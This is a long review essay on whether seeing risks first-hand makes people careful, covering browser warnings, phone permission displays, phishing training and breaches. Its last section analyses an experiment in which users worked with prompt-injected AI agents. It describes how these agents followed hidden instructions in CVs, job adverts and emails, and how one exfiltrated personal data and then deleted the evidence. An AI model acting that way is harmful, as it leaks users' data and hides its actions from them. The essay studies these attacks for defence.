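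The argument fits the browser data fairly well. A malware warning takes a few seconds to read and is nearly always right, so obeying it is worth the time, and most users did. Herley thought certificate warnings were not worth users' time because he could find no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. Felt and colleagues later pointed to apparent attacks on Facebook users in Syria and on Google and GitHub users in China, in which people saw certificate warnings. For a dissident, clicking through could lead to prison. Heeding these warnings may therefore be worthwhile for people at greater risk, even if it wastes the average user's time.

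We can apply the same reasoning to approval prompts. Suppose 1 prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, and each takes 5 seconds to read. A user who reads every prompt and never misses a dangerous one spends

2,000 × 5 seconds = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

for each one she catches. Herley values an hour of a user's time at $14.50, twice the US minimum wage, which makes the cost about $40. If the worst the agent could do is archive some newsletters that she can restore in ten minutes, she would be better off approving everything.

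But suppose the dangerous prompt would send her tax return to a criminal, and she would then spend 40 hours dealing with identity fraud. Reading the prompts takes 2.8 hours and saves 40. If she notices only half of the dangerous prompts, she spends 5.6 hours reading for every 40 she saves. Reading is worthwhile unless she catches fewer than about 7% of the dangerous prompts. In the app-store experiment, people with unchanging warnings still caught 55% of the risky ones after three weeks, but more than a third of their warnings were risky. People may look much less carefully when only 1 in 2,000 warnings is risky.

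The agent's designer can do more than the user to reduce the time spent on harmless prompts. If the software removed 90% of the harmless prompts and none of the dangerous ones, the user would spend about 17 minutes on prompts for each dangerous one, instead of 2.8 hours.

Herley also suggests that users understand the risks better than the experts who advise them. Users' behaviour alone does not show this, because people who learn from experience often give rare losses too little weight, as they did in the experiments with gambles.

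### What makes a warning effective

The evidence is strongest for giving users an obvious safe option, because Felt and colleagues tested this design in a randomized experiment and its effect lasted after release. The evidence for keeping false alarms rare is less direct, coming from the contrast between malware and certificate warnings and from Herley's reasoning about costs. None of the experiments described here changed only a warning's accuracy.

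The evidence for describing a specific threat is more mixed. Felt and colleagues tested new text that named the information at risk, but it hardly changed what people did. Chrome's main warning described the certificate error, and users responded differently to different errors. Firefox left these details for a later step, and the type of error made little difference to its users. A warning may help most if it describes the particular action and what could go wrong, such as sending a tax return to an address the user has never written to.

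A warning also works better if doing nothing keeps the user safe. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails, and those who clicked on a link saw a warning. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw an Internet Explorer warning that did not interrupt them. It fooled 45% of those who saw an Internet Explorer warning that blocked the page until they responded, and none of those who saw Firefox's blocking warning.

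Software can sometimes protect users without asking them to make a decision. When an otherwise normal page tried to load a script from a site on Google's list, Firefox blocked the script without showing a warning. Chrome blocked the whole page and showed a malware warning, leaving users to decide whether to believe it about a site they may have trusted for years.

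## Showing phone users what their apps had done

A browser warning is about something that has not happened yet, but a phone can record what data an installed app reads and show the user that record. Studies of these displays come closer than the browser studies to testing whether direct observation makes people careful, because some of them measured whether people changed a permission.

### How users read Android's permission lists

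In the early 2010s, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and users could accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people noticed and understood these lists. Of 308 Android users who answered an online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones. Four (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten others knew about the list but didn't look, and the remaining ten had never noticed it.

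Reading the list of permissions would not have helped most users much. In the survey, each person answered questions about three permissions, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". While 35% of people knew that it let an app place calls, 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to a credit card. In the laboratory, participants looked at the permissions of an app they already used and said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly.

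Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to look at it. Users saw such a list for about 90% of apps, so they had plenty of opportunity to tire of it.

The lists did influence a minority. Five of the 25 laboratory participants could describe a time they had rejected an app because of its permissions. One had become wary after reading a newspaper article about apps' permissions and privacy policies, which is a form of second-hand observation. Two of the five did very badly when asked to explain permissions. People could become more careful without understanding the risk, as with Chrome's redesigned certificate warning.

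### Counting how often apps read data

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) describes a 22-day trial with 23 people who used their own Android phones. For the first week, the researchers' software only recorded which apps read which data. Participants then received an email and a text message saying they could now use AppOps, a permission manager that Google had hidden in Android. AppOps let them turn off a single permission, such as an app's access to location, while keeping the app.

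For the last eight days, the researchers also scheduled one message a day about location, contacts, the calendar or the call log. Each message gave the number of apps that had read this data and the total number of reads. It named three of the apps, chosen at random, and included a button that opened AppOps.

With only the permission manager, AppOps, 15 of the 23 participants restricted a total of 272 permissions across 76 apps in the week before the messages began. They blocked apps they never used, and permissions for features they did not need. One man turned off a radio app's access to his location because he already knew which stations he liked. But interest soon faded, and the share of participants who opened AppOps fell from 39% on day 10 of the trial to 4% on day 14.

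Once the messages began, 16 people (70%) restricted another 122 permissions. Five of them had restricted nothing the week before. People made 95 of the 122 changes within ten minutes of opening AppOps from a message. The 70% figure comes from the paper's results section, but its abstract gives 58%.

Only 17 of the 125 messages led directly to a restriction. People ignored a third of the messages and chose to keep sharing in response to a quarter, sometimes because they were at work or out running.

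The counts surprised people. All eight interviewed participants said the counts had caught their attention. One man, told of 4,182 accesses, said, "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone." He blocked a weather app's access to his location, then removed the app. People were more likely to open their settings when the count was higher.

In a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy*, Spice (2015) says that people act quickly to limit sharing when they learn exactly how many times it has happened. The trial cannot show that the numbers were responsible, because every message contained them. A plain reminder with the same button might have worked nearly as well. In support of this, only 30 of the 95 permissions that people restricted after a message covered the kind of data the message described. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest that this happened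 because AppOps displayed all of an app's permissions together, so people who came to change one noticed others.

The trial also had no control group that went without messages. It seems unlikely that so many people would have returned to AppOps unprompted, since hardly anyone was still opening it by day 14. But AppOps already listed the apps that had accessed each kind of data, with the most recent first, so the week before the messages does not show what people do without evidence of actual use.

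### Examples from the user's own phone

Another approach is to show people what an app could access before they install it. *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures* (Harbach, 2014) describes two experiments for which Harbach and his colleagues built an imitation of Google's app store with a new permission screen. Android's usual text said that an app could modify the phone's storage. The new screen instead showed users their own photos and said that the app could delete them. For other permissions, it showed three of the user's contacts, three recent calls or a map of their location.

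In the laboratory, 36 people used this store on their own phones. They made six choices, each between two similar apps, one of which requested more permissions, and they could decline both. Another 332 people made the same choices online on behalf of John, an invented friend, and the new screen displayed John's photos and contacts. About half of the people in each experiment saw Android's usual text. The table gives averages across the six choices.

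| Choice | Laboratory, usual text | Laboratory, examples | Online, usual text | Online, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App requesting fewer permissions | 56% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| App requesting more permissions | 40% | 27% | 47% | 32% |
| Neither app | 4% | 27% | 7% | 21% |

The examples made people less likely to choose the more demanding app. On average, people declined both apps rather than switching to the other one. Declining was easy because nobody in the experiment needed either app, and Harbach expects that real users would have kept looking. Most people still accepted a simple weather app, so they were not rejecting everything out of alarm. One said that the weather app's request for location made sense.

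In the laboratory, people who saw the examples spent an average of 7.6 seconds on the permission screen, compared with 3.1 seconds for those who saw the usual text. In the online experiment, 33% of those who saw examples gave the highest rating for how afraid the screen made them of John losing his data, compared with 8% of those who saw the usual text. The most frightened people also spent longer on the screen, whichever version they saw, which fits the affect heuristic.

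Besides the examples, the new screen had slightly larger headings and more alarming text, including a warning that an app with network access could download malware. Some of the effect may have come from the wording.

### What an app could learn from a user's files

Connecting an AI agent to an online account is more like connecting an app to that account than like installing a phone app. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (Harkous, Rahman and colleagues, 2016) studied apps that work with Google Drive, Google's file storage service. Each app requested a fixed set of permissions on a Google consent screen, much as an agent requests Gmail scopes, and users had to accept all of them or none. An app with full access could read or download any file in the account without asking again, even while the user was offline.

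Of the 100 Drive apps the researchers reviewed, 76 requested access to every file, and 64 of those did not need it. A PDF converter, for example, needs only the file the user wants to convert.

In the experiment, 210 people connected their own Drive accounts to the researchers' website. They rated the permissions of several apps as "OK" or "too invasive". The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four screens.

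| What the screen showed | Share of requests people accepted |
|---|---|
| Google's standard list of permissions | 39% |
| Permissions, with the unneeded ones marked | 42% |
| The marked list and a sample from the user's own files | 23% |
| The marked list and something inferred from those files | 16% |

Telling people that an app wanted more access than it needed had no detectable effect on whether they accepted its request. Showing them a sample of what the app could see, such as a photo or the opening of a document, cut acceptance by nearly half. Inferences drawn from users' data were most effective when they involved other people. People accepted only 8% of requests when the screen showed the faces that appeared most often in their photos and the kinds of things in those pictures, compared with 21% when it showed a random photo. For documents, acceptance did not differ significantly between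 showing an excerpt and showing the topics that software had identified in the user's files.

An app that can view only file names and sharing details can learn more than many users would expect. Harkous and colleagues also used software to guess 200 users' interests from file names alone, and 78% of the broad topics it identified were among the top five it found by reading the files. An app could also identify a user's closest collaborators by looking at who shared which files. People who saw this list of collaborators accepted 13% of requests.

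These percentages measure judgements about permissions, not decisions to install an app. The recruitment notice mentioned privacy, which may have made participants more alert to it. But all the participants had been willing to give the researchers full access to their files, so the sample may have left out the most cautious people.

The method would also be harder to use with an agent. The researchers could mark some of a PDF converter's permissions as unneeded because a converter does only one task. An agent might need the tax folder today and the holiday photos tomorrow, so no fixed list can show which access is unneeded. A setup screen could still show what the agent would be able to learn from an account.

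### Apple's location alerts

Apple has shown far more people how their apps actually used data, though not in an experiment. Since 2014, iPhones had occasionally prompted users to decide whether an app should keep using their location in the background, when the app was not open. iOS 13, released in September 2019, made these alerts more prominent. According to Apple, they include a map of where the app recently accessed the user's location, and the user can change the permission when an alert appears. As How-To Geek points out, apps that already had this permission had been collecting the same data before the update, but the alerts made the collection visible to users.

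Location sharing seems to have fallen sharply. MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020) reports figures from Location Sciences, a company that analyses location data for marketers. Apps' access to background location data had fallen by 68%, and sharing while an app was open by 24%. According to iMore's *Background location alerts on iOS 13 are cutting the flow of data*, the company also said 80% of people who installed iOS 13 turned off all background tracking. An executive at another firm, Teemo, said about half of users now agreed to background tracking, down from nearly all three years earlier.

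According to MarTech's *There's been a nearly 70% decline in always-on location data*, the 68% figure is based on two billion location records from September and October 2019, all collected for a single British app publisher. That publisher's users may have had little reason to share their location in the background, whereas users of a navigation or weather app might have kept sharing it.

We also can't attribute the whole decline to the map. Apple did not withhold the alerts from a random group of iPhone users, so there is no comparison group. It also changed users' options for sharing their location. iPhone in Canada's *New iOS 13 Location Privacy Features are Reportedly Working* (2020) lists the earlier options as always, only while using the app, and never. Digiday's *Apple's new privacy features have further rattled the location-based ad market* describes a new option to share location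 just once.

The 24% fall in sharing while apps were open also suggests that more than one thing was at work. The alerts were about background tracking, so they would have reduced sharing with open apps only if people responded by cutting off an app's access entirely. The one-time option could have reduced it directly. Teemo's two figures are even harder to attribute to a single cause, because they are three years apart and other things changed in that time. Digiday notes that more people agreed when they did not know they had a choice.

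### Concreteness, personal relevance and actual use

These designs have up to three features that might each make people more careful. They show particular photos, places or numbers instead of naming a category of access. Most use the person's own data, and some show what an app has done rather than only what it could do.

| Design | Concrete | User's own data | Actual use | What researchers or companies measured |
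|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbach, online | Yes | No | No | Choices in an imitation app store |
| Harbach, laboratory | Yes | Yes | No | Choices in an imitation app store |
| Harkous and colleagues, samples and inferences | Yes | Yes | No | Whether people found permissions too invasive |
| Almuhimedi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permissions changed on people's phones |
| Apple | Yes | Yes | Yes | Location data that companies received |

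Harbach's online experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of concrete examples. The photos and contacts it showed belonged to an invented stranger, yet seeing them still made people less likely to choose the apps that asked for more access. The main reason for doubt is that the wording also changed, which may explain some of the effect.

No study isolates the effect of personal relevance. Harbach's two experiments give a hint, because only the laboratory participants saw their own data. The share choosing the more demanding app fell by about the same amount in both experiments, while the share declining both apps rose more in the laboratory. But the experiments also used different people and settings, which may explain the difference instead. Harbach also describes an earlier study by Egelman in which people logging in to other websites through Facebook mostly ignored the permission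 screen, even when it displayed details from their own profiles. Those users already knew that Facebook had these details. Personal data may have more effect when people have not realized that an app can reach it.

Only Almuhimedi's trial and Apple's alerts showed people how apps had actually used their access, and neither isolates the effect of that information. Researchers could isolate it by randomly telling some people that an app can read their location and others that it has read their location 4,182 times, with the same button under both messages. If the second group restricted more permissions, the evidence of use would be the likely reason.

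None of the designs showed people any harm. The weather app had permission to check its user's location, and nothing bad happened to him as a result. People therefore saw something milder than the direct observation in the popular view, where a user sees an agent misuse its access. The results suggest that people will sometimes restrict software just because it does more than they expected. They don't show whether seeing an agent delete email or leak a document would have a larger effect.

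Users also lose little by restricting a phone app. Participants in Almuhimedi's trial turned off 394 permissions and turned only 7 back on, a few of them because an app had stopped working properly. A user who cuts off her assistant's access to email can no longer ask it to write to her accountant, so she has more reason to leave the permission alone. Access counts may also be less informative for agents. Four thousand location checks by a weather app are hard to justify, but an agent might properly read four thousand messages to find an old receipt its user asked for. Users could recognize overreach only if an agent's activity log showed how each action related to the task.

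### How long the effect lasted

Almuhimedi and colleagues followed people for only about a week after the first message, and the response weakened even in that time. People opened their settings in response to 70% of first messages but only 36% of later ones. They may have grown used to the messages, or they may have already restricted the permissions they cared about, in which case the decline would be a sign that the messages had worked.

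The numbers may also have become less surprising. The first message about each kind of data counted everything since the trial began, a period of 14 to 18 days. The repeat message counted only the previous four days, so it would usually have reported a much smaller number. People opened their settings more often when the count was high, so the smaller counts could explain part of the decline even if people paid just as much attention. The study leaves open whether people became habituated to the messages.

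The other studies provide less evidence about how long the effects last. Harbach and Harkous each tested people in a single session, when the screens were new to them. Harbach's screen showed different photos and contacts each time, which he thought might slow habituation. That fits the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which changing a warning's appearance helped people keep rejecting risky apps. Apple's alerts had been out for only about four months when the figures on location sharing appeared.

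A permission can stay off long after a user stops reading messages about it, so paying attention briefly may be enough to protect her from the apps she already has, though it would not protect her from apps she installs later. Almuhimedi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a delay of just 15 seconds between a privacy notice and the choice it concerned could cancel the notice's effect. In their own trial, the message itself included the button that opened the settings.

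A longer trial is practical. Cao (2020) monitored how 1,780 Android users in ten countries responded to permission requests over 30 days. A study of that size could randomly assign some users to see how often their apps had used permissions, then check months later whether users had turned permissions back on and how much access they had given new apps.

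## Simulated phishing and real data breaches

The phone studies showed people what their apps had done, but no participant had made a mistake or come close to harm. Many employers stage something closer to a real incident. In a phishing attack, a criminal sends a genuine-looking email to steal a password or install malicious software. In embedded phishing training, a company sends its own staff an imitation of such an email, for example one with a link to a new vacation policy. Only employees who click the link, or in some programs also enter their password, see a page explaining that the email was a test, pointing out the clues they missed and giving advice.

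Researchers have followed tens of thousands of employees through simulated phishing tests, and the results are the strongest evidence against the simple version of the popular view, that seeing a risk first-hand reliably makes people careful. If that view were right, the training that comes with these tests should work well, because it shows people their own mistake in their own inbox seconds after they make it. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect, because an agent's user would be watching the agent's mistake rather than her own.

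### Early successes

The first results were encouraging. In laboratory experiments, *Protecting People from Phishing* (Kumaraguru, Rhee and colleagues, 2007) found that two kinds of embedded training worked better than the security notices companies usually sent out. The researchers developed their method into a system called PhishGuru and tested it at a Portuguese internet provider. According to slides from the CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory, people were significantly better at avoiding fake emails two days after training, with no significant decline by the seventh day. *School of Phish* (2009), a study of 515 people, found that trained participants retained what they had learned after 28 days.

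The Portuguese study compared people's results over time but had no untrained comparison group, so changes in its results could reflect differences between the emails rather than training. In the trial reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), the share of people who clicked ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email first and the password email later would see clicks fall by 29 points even if nobody had learned anything.

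### Larger trials at work

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company whose more than 56,000 employees work in fields such as logistics, transport and finance. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees. Employees failed a test if they did something dangerous, such as entering their password on the linked site. A random half of the employees saw a training page whenever they failed, and the other half got no sign that anything had happened.

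The half who received training failed more often, 2,730 times compared with 2,155 for the others, or on roughly 4.6% of emails compared with 3.7%. Reading the training page was voluntary, so the trial does not show what effect compulsory training would have had.

The same trial tested warnings. A third of the employees saw a one-line notice above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious, a third saw a longer notice that listed the reasons, and a third saw neither. Employees without a notice failed 2,994 times, compared with 998 for the short notice and 893 for the long one. The short notice therefore cut failures by two thirds, while showing people their own mistakes seems to have increased failures. Each warning was about the specific email the employee was reading. The warnings also had an unusual advantage because the company put them only on its test emails, so employees saw no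 false alarms and may have worked out that a notice meant a test.

Ho and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly phishing tests in 2023. Clicking the link in the email counted as a failure. The health system randomly divided employees into five groups. Those in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and each came in a general version and a version about the email they had clicked on.

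Across the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. By the end, 56% of all employees had failed at least once. Employees also had to take a yearly security course, and those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

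Ho and colleagues measured how long people stayed on the training pages.

| Training page | Closed at once | Median time on page | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| General exercise | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Advice about the email | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Exercise about the email | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

Browsers that block scripts may have produced some of the zeros. People completed 23% of their first training sessions and 24% of later ones, so the short visits do not seem to be due to fatigue.

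Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested which part of the training makes it effective. They sent three fake emails over about six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Of the employees who entered their details on the fake site, some saw a training page, some got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training, some got both, and some got neither. The table covers employees who failed at least one test.

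| Response to a failed test | Clicked in all three tests | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email with a threat of training | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 5.6% | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The fall from 7.9% to 0.7% is based on small numbers, 10 people out of 127 compared with 1 out of 151. Training did not significantly reduce clicks, but the email did, even though it taught nothing about how to recognize phishing. The researchers conclude that training works by reminding people of phishing, and that its content adds little. However, their comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a reminder from the threat of consequences, because the email also told people that their manager knew and that another mistake would take up their time.

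Newer studies have not supported the early optimism about training. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated this kind of study with a standard scale for how hard a phishing email is to spot, and found that training still did not work. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of tests on 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked in one test clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Most of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised a person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

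That estimate is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking, and the adjustment may have missed some lasting differences between people. Still, in the model behind the 7.1-point figure, the increase was 4.1 points when the next email used none of the same tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 11.1 points when it used all of them. That pattern is hard to reconcile with learning from mistakes, because people who had learned from the first email should have found a similar one easier to spot.

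### Why the tests taught so little

Some early studies may have overstated the benefits of training because of differences between emails. In the randomized trials, trained and untrained employees received the same emails, so such differences cannot explain the disappointing results.

The short visits are a better explanation for the small benefit at UC San Diego Health. Someone who closes the page immediately may not observe that she has failed a test. But inattention alone would not make people do worse, as the trained employees in Lain's first trial did. Hydari and colleagues also found that people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within 10 seconds.

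They think the reason is that the tests had no consequences. An employee who clicks and sees a friendly page has, in a sense, learned that clicking is safe, as participants in Barron's experiments grew bolder after a run of harmless choices. The success of the emails copied to managers fits this explanation. But nobody at Hydari's university was penalized for clicking, so the study could not test whether a penalty would have helped.

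Another possibility is that the training page made people feel protected. After their first trial, Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees and received 151 complete answers. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that "the company is protecting me from bad emails". In interviews for the later study, some people had mistaken the test for a real attack and were reassured because they thought the training page meant the company had stopped it. Similarly, a user who learns that automatic review has blocked an agent's harmful action might decide that she can safely give the agent more access instead of tightening its permissions.

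Lain and colleagues also argue that people fall for phishing mainly because they aren't paying attention, and less because they don't know what it looks like. Even the employees most prone to failing felt that the training told them nothing new. If inattention is the main cause, a mistake can repeat what someone already knows without helping her remember it when she is busy.

### The best case for training

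The first company Lain studied already ran an awareness campaign, and UC San Diego Health already required a yearly course, so these trials measured the effect of adding one more training page. Defenders of training can fairly object that the trials did not compare trained people with untrained ones.

The 1.7-point average also understates the effect on people who saw that page, because it includes people in the trained groups who had not yet failed a test and so had never received training. After the first month, 9.7% of employees had failed. If about a third of the trained groups had seen a page by the time of a typical test, and the page affected nobody else, it would have reduced the failure rate among those who had seen it by about 5 points (1.7 ÷ 1/3). Even with that reduction, many of them would still have clicked on the vacation email.

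Better training might do more. At UC San Diego Health, people who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who had received one but not completed it. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish an exercise. Ho and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people who finished a page of advice showed no such improvement. But finishing the exercise required answering every question, while finishing the advice only required clicking a button below it, so the exercise may have selected for more careful people.

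Hydari and colleagues found that the effect of clicking also depended on the design of the page. Clicking raised the chance of another click by 6.2 points when the page had none of the features they studied. The increase was 1.3 points when the page dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts that had led people to click, and close to zero when it also urged them to report suspicious emails. The university paired each design with a particular fake email instead of assigning designs at random, so the emails may account for some of the difference.

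Training might also be useful if it leads more people to report attacks, since one quick report can protect everyone else. Lain's first trial suggests that if a real attack reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one would probably do so within five minutes. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. In Hydari's data, people who had clicked on a fake email and seen a training page were 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next one.

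Proofpoint, whose platform delivered the training at UC San Diego Health, does not dispute the results. It says they were predictable from research on learning and offers advice on doing better. In saying so, it concedes that the usual method does little, which is enough to undermine the claim that people become careful once they have seen a risk for themselves.

### After a real data breach

Staged incidents may fail because they aren't real, whereas data breaches are real and can expose a person's own passwords or identity documents. In *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) used records from the home computers of 249 people who had consented to monitoring. Sixty-three of them had an account with one of the services that announced a breach in 2017 or 2018, most often Yahoo. Only 21 of the 63 (33%) changed their password for that service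 after the announcement, 8 of them (13% of the 63) within three months.

Even 21 may overstate how many people reacted to the breach, because 223 of the 249 participants changed at least one password somewhere over the two years, so some of the later changes were probably routine. Twelve of the 21 chose a new password no stronger than the old one. An attacker could also try to guess similar passwords from the exposed one, and the 21 people had an average of 30 of these each. Fourteen of them changed at least one of these within a month, and those 14 changed four on average.

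Bhagavatula and colleagues did not know which participants had heard about the breaches. This is a serious limitation, because people who never heard about a breach could not have learned from it. The sample was also small and included many students and programmers.

In 2017, attackers stole data on more than 146 million people from Equifax, a company that keeps records of Americans' borrowing. The data included Social Security numbers, which criminals can use to take out loans in other people's names. For *I've Got Nothing to Lose* (2018), Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues interviewed 24 Americans a few months after the breach. Of these, 19 named identity theft as a likely result, but 17 did not assume that it would affect them personally. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, where the researchers worked, more than half of those who knew about the breach and its risks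 took no protective measures.

Some participants thought they were too poor to be worth robbing. One said of her bad credit record, "Nobody can hurt me, it's already at the lowest place." Others felt reassured because they hadn't received a warning letter or seen a strange transaction. Many preferred to wait until something went wrong before acting. Some who did take one precaution then felt safe enough to overlook other precautions.

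Waiting was not always foolish. The main protection was a credit freeze, which stops lenders from seeing a person's record and so makes it hard for a thief to borrow in her name. She had to request one from each of three companies, at $5 to $10 apiece in many states, and pay again to lift it. Zou and colleagues cite an average loss of $1,343 among identity theft victims who lost money. By the reasoning Herley applied to phishing, a $30 freeze would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of such a loss by at least

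30 ÷ 1,343 ≈ 2.2 percentage points

This leaves out her time, the distress of being a victim and the cost of lifting the freeze. Someone who thought a freeze would reduce her risk by less than that could reasonably do nothing.

A breach also gives people little to observe. The theft happens on a company's computers, and any fraud may come much later, through a different company, with no visible link to the breach. A person who changes her password or freezes her credit doesn't see a benefit either, because if these steps work, nothing happens. Although her own data is involved, her experience is closer to reading a news story than to watching someone misuse the data. Misuse by an agent can be just as hard to see. A user may notice if an agent deletes her email, but her inbox may look the same after it forwards a copy of her tax return to a stranger.

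### When experience failed to teach

The phone users in Almuhimedi's trial did respond to what they saw, but they could protect themselves with one quick change to a setting. Breach victims had to work out whether they were affected and what to do, then spend money or effort protecting themselves. Employees in the phishing tests couldn't protect themselves with a single decision, because they had to notice each new fake email while working.

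People seem to have learned little from experience when they didn't take in what had happened, when they lost nothing or someone else appeared to have dealt with the problem, and when staying safe required constant attention or an effort with no visible reward. The researchers did not vary most of these conditions separately, so we cannot say which matters most.

Users need to change a permission only once, but they have to pay attention to every approval prompt. The phishing trials therefore cast more doubt on whether an incident will make users read their prompts than on whether it will make them restrict access. The trials are also a reason to be cautious about the proposal to train agent users with simulated attacks, at least if the training ends with a page that users can close.

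### Stories about other people's incidents

People also learn from incidents they did not experience. In *Stories as Informal Lessons About Security*, Rader, Wash and Brooks (2012) surveyed 301 students and found that most had learned from a story about a security incident, usually told by family or friends. The stories affected how they thought about security and what they did later. Many had passed a story on, so one incident could influence several people.

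Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues, in *Replication*, repeated the survey with 299 people of more varied ages and education and confirmed many of the findings. Younger and better-educated people in this sample were less likely to change their thinking because of a story. If these people are also among the first to use agents, stories about agents may have less effect on them.

Surveys like these probably make stories look more powerful than they are, because people are likely to forget the ones that made no impression. They also rely on people's own accounts of whether they changed. *Do Stories Help People Adopt Two-factor Authentication* (Fennell and Wash, 2019) tested stories meant to persuade people to protect their accounts with a second proof of identity as well as a password. Across three studies, the stories made people more willing to do so, but the researchers could not find out why, and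 people who are willing may still not change the setting.

In the Equifax interviews, many of the participants who did protect themselves had acted on advice from someone they trusted. This may be one reason a friend's story could work when an announcement doesn't. A friend whose agent deleted her email can describe the damage and explain which permission she has since turned off.

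## An experiment with 303 people and compromised agents

In February 2026, researchers published a test for users of AI agents that resembles the fake phishing emails some employers send their staff. On their platform, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), people do ordinary tasks with agents that an attacker has secretly compromised. After running it with 303 people, the researchers concluded that facing a simulated attack can change how people think about security more than an abstract warning can. They propose a "security flight simulator" in which users could practise.

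That conclusion is close to the popular view, and this time the evidence comes from people using agents. The experiment is good evidence that people rarely notice when an agent has been compromised. But it did not compare people who experienced an attack with people who only read a warning, so it cannot show whether experience or a warning works better.

### Nine tasks with a hidden attack

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and 89% had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of the nine tasks below.

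| Task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Obeyed hidden text in a job advert and spelled "University" the German way |
| Choose the best job candidate | Favoured a candidate whose CV contained invisible instructions |
| Write a medical report | Overstated a patient's risk because of a tampered depression questionnaire |
| Assess a job candidate's code | Misjudged the code because of instructions in its comments |
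| Answer a question from the web | Stopped searching and made up its citations |
| Advise on adding software to a project | Recommended a malicious package described in a planted guide |
| Book a medical appointment, then a flight | Put the user's health details in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | Sent personal information to the attacker |
| Compare two taxi services | Added $10 to one company's price |

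In the email task, the participant asks the agent to go through a mailbox and reply to messages. One message, from the attacker, contains instructions for the agent. The agent collects personal details from other emails, sends them to the attacker in a reply, and then deletes both the attacker's message and its own reply. Unless the participant saw one of these two messages before the agent deleted it, little in the mailbox would show what had happened.

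The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs. Newer agents may resist more of them, but the researchers wanted to know what people notice once an attack has succeeded. Every task involved an attacker except the flight booking, where the agent carried private details over from one job to the next. We can therefore learn little from the results about an agent that deletes too much on its own initiative.

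Each participant had one of three protections, so no group worked without one. The first was an abstract warning, a disclaimer shown once at the start. The second was an icon and a short warning beside every response from the agent. The third was an alert that interrupted participants when the agent produced something suspicious and required them to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

### How often people noticed

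The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in what the agent produced. Answering "yes" or "unsure" counted as noticing.

| Protection | Tasks in which people noticed something | Group size in the methods section | Group size in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 101 | 183 |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 103 | 60 |
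| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 99 | 60 |

People correctly described the attack in 2.7% of tasks with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of those given the disclaimer noticed it, so its poor result mostly reflects people who didn't see it and is weaker evidence of whether reading it helps.

The two sets of group sizes do not match. The paper's overall rate of 14.1% fits groups of 183, 60 and 60, whereas the sizes in the methods section would give about 18%, so the results seem to be based on the unequal groups. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one of them, and the paper does not explain how this happened. If some people joined the disclaimer group at a different time or in a different way, they may also have differed from the others in how likely they were to notice an attack. The alert's advantage is still believable, because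 it is large and browser warnings that block a page also work better than those that don't.

Every task in the experiment also included an attack. A participant who answered "unsure" every time would therefore have got a perfect score for noticing, and an alert about suspicious output might well encourage that answer. The rise in correct descriptions is better evidence, though an alert could have helped people find the right description. The researchers knew where the attacks were because they had planted them, whereas an alert in a real product would miss some attacks and interrupt people over harmless actions.

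Even with those advantages, the alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
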